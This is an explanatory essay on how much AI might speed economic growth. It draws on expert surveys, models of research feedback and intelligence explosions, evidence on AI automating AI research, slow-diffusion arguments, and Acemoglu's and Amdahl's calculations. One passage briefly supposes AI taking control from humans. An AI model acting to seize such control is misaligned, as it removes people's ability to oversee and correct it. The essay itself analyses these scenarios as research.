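The economists' overall forecast takes account of everything they expect, including how likely each scenario is. They forecast growth of 2.5%, barely above the recent average of 2.4%. This is somewhat more optimistic than it looks, because an ageing population will hold growth down, and the official and private long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with are only 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists most often explained their caution by saying that businesses take decades to make full use of a new technology.

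Even if AI progresses so rapidly that machines beat people at most kinds of work by 2030, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The country last had a decade of faster growth in the 1990s. Still, the extra growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast, roughly as much as it has grown since 2016.

Other effects in this scenario would be more noticeable. The share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, the highest share since the late 1930s. The economists were also much less certain. The median economist saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1%, and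 the same chance that it would be above 7%.

No group expected growth close to 30% a year. But a quarter of the AI experts gave 10% or more as their best guess for annual growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. Growth that fast would meet Nadella's test, at least for one country.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the category for famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for the economists' experience and location, which made little difference, but they couldn't adjust for how interested people were in AI. They also acknowledge that participants may have relied too much on past growth, because the survey showed them a chart of it. A British forecaster who relied on past growth in 1800 would have been about right for thirty years and then increasingly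 wrong.

### What the economists disagree about

People who disagree about AI's effect on the economy may differ over how good AI will become, or over what very good AI would do to the economy. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that the first disagreement was the important one. Karger and colleagues concluded that it was the second.

They measured how widely the forecasts were spread and divided the spread (technically, the variance) into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, the results were:

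| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, for a given pace of AI progress | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, for a given pace | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in experts' forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Where economists do disagree, it is almost entirely about how much growth a given pace of AI progress would produce.

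The forecasts for 2025–2029 show why. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. That is a big difference of opinion about AI. But economists think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so the difference hardly changes their overall forecasts:

(0.20 − 0.067) × 1 point ≈ 0.13 points

When the same economists all assumed moderate AI progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ranged from 2.2% to 3.0%.

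Disagreement about the pace of AI progress matters little to these economists because they expect even rapid progress to have a small effect. For someone who thinks rapid progress would raise growth from 3% to 30%, the same disagreement would change expected growth by about 3.6 percentage points, and whether such AI arrives would be the most important question. So Cunningham could be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect much larger effects than most of this sample did.

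Karger and colleagues also caution that two people who both assumed rapid progress may have pictured different AI systems, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about the economy was really about AI. For this calculation, the researchers had to combine slow and moderate progress, so disagreement over which is more likely counts as disagreement about growth. Combining them probably doesn't change the result much, because the median economist's growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

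### Do the two surveys conflict?

The LEAP panel gives AI a one-in-three chance of being as important as agriculture by 2040, while the experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the economy of 2050 to grow at about today's rate. These views seem to conflict, but the LEAP panel holds both. When it answered a shorter version of the economic questions in February 2026, its median expert expected growth of 3.0% a year in the late 2040s, much the same as Karger and colleagues' own sample had forecast. The panel made this forecast even though it thought rapid progress more likely than that sample had. The median LEAP economist gave it a 20% chance, compared with 10%.

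Part of the answer is that the ratings on Silver's scale are average probabilities, which include unlikely outcomes, whereas the growth figures are medians, which mostly ignore them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 65% chance that growth will be 2.5% and a 35% chance that it will be 10%. Their median forecast is 2.5%, but their average is 5.1%.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the panellists also gave a growth rate that they thought had only a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. Anyone who believed there was a 35% chance of 10% growth would have put that rate at 10% or above, but LEAP's median expert put it at about 6%. So the typical panellist seems to think that AI could reach level 9 without raising economic growth close to 10% a year.

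Output figures miss much of what inventions change. The printing press is at level 9, yet growth stayed very slow for centuries afterwards. Nuclear weapons are also at level 9, and their effect on growth was negligible. AI could therefore get a 9 from the panel without being transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it, so the panel's 35% is not an estimate of the chance of another industrial revolution by 2040.

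Health may be another example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a LEAP survey from June and July 2026. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would be about 500,000 a year in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million. Most people would call a technology that did this one of the greatest inventions ever, whatever happened to GDP. But the same experts expected people's satisfaction with their lives to hardly change.

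The two surveys largely agree on the most likely outcome. Economists expect growth in total factor productivity to rise from about 1% a year to 1.5% by 2050. Karger and colleagues point out that this is similar to the boost from computers and the internet in the late 1990s, and the internet is one of Silver's examples of level 8. The main difference is that the economists expect faster growth to last much longer than the internet boom, which lasted about a decade.

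GDP may not be a useful measure of the most extreme outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the economic survey, describes the reasoning of the 20% of participants who expected the fastest growth. Some of them doubted that American GDP would mean much in a radically changed world, or that the United States would still exist. If AI took control from humans, as in Silver's example of level 10, the growth rate would not be people's main concern.

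The experts disagree substantially about what would happen if AI outperformed people at most kinds of work while people remained in charge. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects American growth of 3.5% a year by the late 2040s. The median expert in LEAP's summer survey expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance that they would grow by at least 10%. For developing countries, the median forecast was close to 6%, less than a third of the rate in Amodei's dream scenario.

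## Why might AI speed up growth more than the Industrial Revolution did?

Some forecasters, including some economists, think growth could reach 30% a year, mainly because AI might do the research that produces new technology, which steam engines and dynamos never did. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect even very rapid progress in AI to add only about one percentage point a year to American growth.

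The machines of the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced muscle. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides production into physical work, which machines can do, and the instructions that direct it, which have to come from people or AI. A power loom wove faster than any weaver, but somebody had to watch it and mend the broken threads. A country that wanted much more from its machines therefore needed more people too, and it couldn't manufacture them. People also had to think of every improvement, because a machine like Watt's engine couldn't help design the next one.

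Printing helped scientists share results, and computers do calculations that would take a person centuries. But it still takes more than twenty years to raise and train a new scientist. If an AI system could do a scientist's whole job, a company could add researchers by renting more chips. The new researchers' ideas would raise output, and the extra output would pay for more researchers.

The numbers could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many researchers one AI company could run if its models were good enough. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day:

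10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000 researchers

They say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic. But even two million would be far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

### The equation for ideas

A large number of researchers doesn't guarantee faster growth, because ideas may become harder to find. Economists usually study this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Call the level of technology A and the amount of research R:

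new technology each year = c × A^φ × R^λ

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers increases the output of new technology. It is normally below 1, because researchers duplicate and hinder one another's work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce 68% more new technology a year.

The exponent φ (phi) measures the net effect of existing technology on the search for more. Old discoveries can make new ones easier, as the microscope did for biology, but they can also make new ones harder, because people tend to find the easy things first. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder.

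The growth rate of technology is the amount added each year divided by the existing stock, A. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever φ is below 1. For example, if φ is 0.5 and A has quadrupled, researchers add twice as much each year as before, but to a stock four times as large, so the growth rate has halved.

Now suppose that research grows in proportion to A. This could happen because better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or because a richer economy pays for twice as many. Putting A in place of R gives:

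growth rate = constant × A^(φ + λ − 1)

Whether growth speeds up now depends on whether φ and λ add up to more than 1. If they add up to 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15%. If they add up to 0.8, each doubling multiplies it by 2^−0.2, a decrease of about 13%. The table shows both cases over ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times larger.

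| φ + λ | Growth rate after each doubling of A | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% lower | A quarter of what it was | About 400 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | The same | 200 years |
| 1.2 | 15% higher | Four times what it was | About 116 years |

I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). He gave a good reason to expect a feedback loop, but not to expect that it would be strong enough to cause an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find. In the 0.8 case, progress slows down even though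 machines keep designing better machines forever.

### When people were the loop

A similar loop may have operated for most of history, with people in the place of AI. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, those ideas help produce more food, and more food supports more people. He found that the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to its size, as this account predicts.

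Kremer also looked for a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut four regions off from one another: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. When Europeans sailed to the other three some ten thousand years later, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The pattern is striking, but four cases can't prove much, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

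The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen by more than half since. Extra output no longer produced extra people, so countries got more researchers mainly by sending a larger share of people into research. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million in 1987, but growth did not speed up. Jones designed his equation to explain this.

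In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with this kind of feedback to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the model's median projection, output becomes infinite in about 2047 if the old pattern continues. Roodman didn't believe this would happen, but he took the result as a sign that steady growth isn't the only pattern consistent with history. His fit has the same problems with the early data and the recent slowdown in growth as Hanson's growth modes.

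Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report also for Open Philanthropy, connected this history to AI. If a shortage of people stopped growth from accelerating, then AI that can replace people in research would restore the old link between more output and more research, because extra output can buy more computers. This part of the argument rests mainly on the well-documented fact that modern economies are slow to turn extra income into extra researchers, and it doesn't depend much on the figures for 10,000 BC.

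### Machines that make machines

A second loop would speed up growth even without new ideas. At present, adding machines gives diminishing returns because there are only so many people to work with them. Crafts's calculation for Victorian Britain gives capital a weight of 0.3, so doubling the machines but not the workers in such an economy would raise output by only about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, doubling them would double output.

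Suppose that £3 worth of machines produces £1 of output a year, roughly the ratio in rich countries today. If the owners reinvest a quarter of the output, the stock of machines and the output both grow by about 8% a year before wear and tear, much faster than any rich country grows now. To reach 30% a year, the owners would have to reinvest nearly all the output, or the machines would have to become more productive. Each improvement in technology would then raise the growth rate itself, because each machine's output would sooner cover the cost of replacing it and adding more machines.

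Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek give this second loop the larger role in their review of the theory, first published in 2020 and revised in 2026. They conclude that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would bring the change sooner but might not be enough alone. Their conclusion is less familiar than Good's, and fully automating production would require robots as well as clever software.

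In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added automation to both feedback loops. They found that growth could become explosive even if people still did some of the work, provided the remaining feedback was strong enough. They also showed how a few essential tasks that are hard to automate could hold back the rest.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They thought most of them were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it was unjustified.

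The most dramatic recent result comes from a model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), in which progress in one kind of research helps the others and the extra output pays for more research in all of them. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, where AI did all software research but other sectors were only 5% automated, growth became infinite within six years. In the model, these feedback loops reinforce one another, so none has to be strong enough to produce explosive growth alone. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, which hasn't happened, and other assumptions would give a very different date. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, calls forecasts from this family of models "radically assumption-sensitive".

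The loops also run at very different speeds. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress in AI by itself:

| Loop | Odds that it is strong enough alone |
|---|---|
| AI improves the software that AI runs on | About 50% |
| AI designs better chips | About 65% |
| AI helps to build more chip factories | About 80% |

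The odds are judgements that draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors on the 2026 paper, so they aren't independent support for that paper. The loop most likely to work is also the slowest, because a chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can put better software to use within days. A sudden acceleration would therefore have to come from software, the loop Forethought is least sure about.

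### What researchers have measured

For the economy as a whole, φ and λ seem to add up to far less than 1. In the best-known estimates, published in 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy, they assumed λ was 1 and found φ was about −2.1. With those values, research has to grow more than eightfold each time technology doubles to keep growth steady. If research only doubled, the growth rate would fall by more than three-quarters.

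If AI improved only as fast as it made the rest of the economy more productive, the feedback loop between AI and new ideas would soon weaken. Much of the debate is therefore about AI software, where progress has been much faster and ideas may not be running out so quickly.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to research in three areas of AI. Chan and colleagues report these results as a ratio, λ ÷ (1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, and the ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The central estimates all suggest acceleration, but only the third range is entirely above 1.

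Chan and colleagues then calculate what would happen if the central estimates were right and AI did all AI research. The averages of the three are 1.40 for λ and −0.01 for φ, which add up to 1.39. Each doubling of software efficiency would therefore speed up progress by about 31%, and the next doubling would take only 76% as long. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, the recent rate for the efficiency of training:

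4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months for nine doublings

By then, AI software would be improving about ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

Nine doublings would make software about 500 times more efficient on the same chips. A similar gain has happened before. Cunningham and colleagues note that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. But over those seven years researchers also got far more chips for experiments, and more powerful ones, while in this scenario their chips would stay the same.

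The estimate of 1.40 for λ suggests that this difference matters. Taken literally, it means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, although researchers normally get in one another's way. It seems more likely that some of the progress credited to researchers came from their growing supply of chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the estimated returns too high. They also give reasons why the estimates could be too low, including that most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

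This evidence has other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which is a poor guide to what happens inside companies that publish little. The estimates also concern how efficiently developers can train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. Nobody knows whether improving the two kinds of efficiency gets harder at the same rate. Economists have tested equations of this type on growth of a few percent a year, so applying them to growth many times faster is a guess.

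Scott Alexander, writing from outside the profession, reaches much the same view in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast and doubts that anyone else knows it either.

### How fast a loop can run

In the 1.2 case in the table, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into about 155 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes technology will become infinite, and he takes the singularity to mean that the equation must stop being accurate sometime before that date. The model can still be useful until then, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they run out of food.

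He also shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. If each year's new technology were proportional to A × log(A), growth would speed up without limit, but technology would still be finite at every date. Jones's equation can't produce this pattern because it allows only powers of A. So economists who use it may predict a singularity partly because of the equation's form.

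Ord's more practical point is about the generation time, his term for how long one trip around the loop takes. A company has to train a new model before the model can help with the next one, and according to Chan and colleagues the largest training runs can take three months or more. If the generation time stays fixed, a singularity is impossible however much each model improves on the last, because only a limited number of generations fit into a year.

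This is only moderately reassuring. Suppose each generation takes three months, the first new model is twice as capable as the last, the next is four times as capable as that one, and the next two improve by factors of eight and sixteen:

2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024

After one year, the models would be a thousand times more capable by whatever measure the company used. That increase is finite, but hardly anyone affected would care about the difference between it and an infinite one. Companies can also shorten the generation time by repeatedly improving a model after its initial training, though it's unclear how far that can go.

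### Whether the loop has started

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning it works with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

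That is a very fast rise, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has checked the ratings. A 26% share also implies a smaller effect than it may seem to. If that part of the work took no time and the rest went no faster, the company would finish everything in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 35%.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says that people still set its research priorities and that they had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. It aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

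Evidence about the quality of AI's research is mixed. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. AI systems have also found better solutions than human experts did to one problem in AI safety research. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In the two cases that Kirgis and colleagues studied, agents did all the engineering, but experts rejected their conclusions.

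If the loop were already strong, AI should be improving noticeably faster than before. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, that it had seen no sustained doubling of the pace. Epoch's index of AI capabilities also shows little acceleration. It rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's earlier estimate of about 15 a year since April 2024. AI has been improving quickly, but the large increase in its share of the work during 2026 hasn't yet produced a matching increase in the pace of improvement.

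Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate how strong the loop is. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a small improvement:

1. Suppose AI algorithms become 10% more efficient. On the usual relationship between computing power and test scores, the next model gains about 0.6 points on Epoch's index.
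2. Each point has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, so research becomes nearly 6% more productive.
3. Ideas are now a little harder to find, and research has to be about 10% more productive to keep progress going at the same rate.

The loop therefore supplies a little over half of what it needs to sustain itself. It would sustain itself if each point on the index raised research productivity by 15% rather than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI isn't in a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the 9% figure has been rising and could pass 15% soon.

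They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its inputs are shaky. The 9% comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity. In one survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four. But in a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but programmers may be no better at judging how much the tools help them.

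The threshold of 15% is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but published estimates for the leading models range from about 2.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times, the threshold would be about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. At 2.5 times, it would be about 18%.

Research input may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If input is growing that much faster but progress isn't, each unit of research is achieving less, and the true threshold is higher than 15%.

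Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI might not speed up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad abilities that most of the economy pays for. A program can test thousands of small changes to an algorithm and keep the ones that work, but it can't test ways of running a hospital as quickly or get results as clear. Narrow abilities are enough to sustain the acceleration, so AI could rapidly get better at improving AI while economic output grew at its usual rate. Chan and colleagues' 17 months would then apply mostly to what happened inside a few companies.

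Better data would narrow these uncertainties considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. The companies could also randomly assign more chips to some research teams and more AI researchers to others, then compare the results. They don't currently publish how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers, which is one of the most important numbers in the calculation.

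## Why might AI change the world only as fast as earlier technologies did?

A company that automated its own research would still have to persuade hospitals, courts and building firms to use the results. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor expect in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's economic effects will take decades, even if progress inside the laboratories becomes arbitrarily fast. So they were puzzled when interest in the essay surged after the release of GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether their view is right.

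### From the laboratory to the workplace

The essay divides progress into four stages, each with its own speed limits.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Herding around popular ideas, and the cost of computing power |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products, such as an AI code editor | Having to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly |
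| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Regulation, and the need for many people to agree |

*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month, in which superintelligence emerges in a relatively isolated research lab. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research and everyday use advance each other, so a lab can't get very far ahead of the rest of the world.

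They put the least weight on limits to invention. One study they cite analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI may be such a field, since nearly all language models still use the transformer, a network design from 2017. But models have improved enormously while still using it, so this limit hasn't held them back much yet.

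The limits on innovation are more convincing. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play millions of games against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and learning from the data, but this took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough before its makers could put more cars on the road. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each one. It may also need experiments on people to discover something new about medicines or economic policy, and societies rightly limit such experiments.

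Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a social media company's recommendation system can need about a million lines of ordinary code around the AI model. That example is less convincing now because AI agents write a lot of ordinary code.

Adoption is slow even when a product costs nothing extra. Almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 made the choice automatic.

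Diffusion is usually the slowest stage. Electricity, for example, gave its main boost to growth forty years after the first power stations. Diffusion is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to spot in advance. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool meant to warn of sepsis early. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection.

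Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI can help install itself. An agent can read a company's manuals, write software that links its old systems, and operate programs through the same screens the staff use. This should shorten the technical stages of adoption. In 2025, though, OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to get its models working there. An agent also can't change a law or take the blame for a bad diagnosis. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though better designs exist.

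New companies could get around some of these obstacles because they have no habits to unlearn. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, interviewer Yascha Mounk suggests that firms built around AI from the start could rely much less on human judgement. They might then displace established firms without waiting for them to adapt. This seems plausible in software and advertising, but much less so for hospitals, which need licences, buildings and patients' trust.

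### Jobs that consist of supervising AI

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of work will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it. They see a precedent in the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual labour, whereas factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring machines, programming them and dealing with breakdowns. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on what truck drivers do besides driving, which includes inspections, repairs, guarding the freight and paperwork. These tasks are all harder to automate than steering along a motorway.

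They prefer audits, alarms and reversible actions to having a person approve everything an AI does. They think that under such a system, either the person would start to approve actions without checking them, or the system would lose out to a less careful competitor. They expect companies to pay for better controls because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had the strongest reputation for safety, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell its self-driving division.

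This picture assumes that people working with AI will remain about as capable as AI alone in most jobs. To make the assumption testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments come close to contradicting the second prediction, but they tested whether people would give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Many people make that small sacrifice willingly, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests like that. However, the AI won mainly because it was fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that speed rarely matters outside games like chess.

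Software engineering is the best place to check the forecast about jobs, because AI is most capable there and few regulations slow it down. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, from June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and answering for it if it fails. AI has reduced the time spent on the middle layer. Narayanan told Persuasion that each layer is roughly a third of the job, and that the outer two have grown to fill the time saved.

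A study by Federal Reserve economists, cited in the essay, finds that employment of software engineers in the United States is still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. That is far from mass replacement, but if the slowdown continued for five years, there would be about 14% fewer of these jobs than without AI.

The essay also questions companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and only 2% because of what it was already doing. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The New York figure is weak evidence because companies fill in the form themselves, and the form doesn't cover slower hiring, which according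 to the essay is the main way AI reduces employment.

### What changed in 2026

The original essay of April 2025 treated self-improving AI as almost irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated in September 2025 that better technical design couldn't remove obstacles outside the AI system, but they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did learn to improve itself. Narayanan was more cautious at a conference in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, made future effects unlike past ones. He still thinks that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

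In a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. A criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. The two argue that safety depends instead on whether defenders can use AI as well as attackers can, and on how much governments invest in preparing for attacks.

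Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the economic half of their argument. Growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that had seemed easy to automate were gaining workers and pay. He was much more worried about the risks, because even developers don't know what new abilities a model will have.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known attempt to put a number on a modest effect, in his 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". He used a rule called Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving. He estimated both for the following ten years:

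1. Language models and similar AI could affect about 19.9% of the work in the American economy, according to earlier research.
2. A study of computer vision had found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of the cases where it was technically possible. That leaves 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 4.6% of the work.
3. In two trials, AI had saved an average of 27% of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 14.4%.
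4. Multiplying the two results gives 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%.

So total factor productivity would be at most 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. That is only slightly more than the 0.05 points that Crafts attributes to cheaper steam engines in late Victorian factories and mines. Acemoglu thought 0.66% was probably too high, because the trials had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks reduced his estimate to 0.53%.

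Newer AI systems have made the first three numbers he needed out of date. The 19.9% comes from judgements made in 2023 about what the language models of the time could speed up, before agents could work alone for hours. The 23% depends on what cameras and image recognition cost at the time, and the price of a given level of AI performance has since fallen steeply. The third number comes from two trials, one that gave customer service staff a tool based on GPT-3 and one that gave professionals the first version of ChatGPT to help them write. The share of costs that goes to labour has changed much less.

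Since the formula is a simple product, anyone can update it. Doubling the share of work affected, the share worth automating and the labour saving makes the result eight times as large:

0.66% × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 5.3% over ten years

That is about half a percentage point a year, roughly the boost that the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and got a middle estimate of 0.68 points a year. Acemoglu's method is therefore still useful, but his 0.66% reflects the AI of 2023 more than that of 2026.

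The formula also leaves out new scientific discoveries, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. This is the most important omission if AI takes over research, as people who expect explosive growth think it will. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes unreliable when a technology transforms a large part of the economy.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI reduces 80 of them to nothing while the other 20 stay the same. The job now takes 20 hours, so it runs five times faster, and no improvement in the AI can make it any faster than that. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *k*, then:

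overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. It also shows why steady technical progress can produce smaller and smaller benefits. In the table, AI doubles its speed every year on the 80 hours of work it can do.

| Year | AI's part | People's part | Total | Gain in speed over the year before |
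|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 hours | 20 hours | 100 hours | |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 11% |

By the fifth year, people's part takes up 89% of the total time, up from 20% at the start. The AI is still improving as quickly as ever, but each year's improvement shortens the customer's wait for the finished job by less than the last.

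The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy in their 2026 paper "Past Automation and Future A.I.". In their model, machines improve much faster than people do, and growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks, including research. But the tasks left to people are slow steps, or "weak links", that limit total output. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

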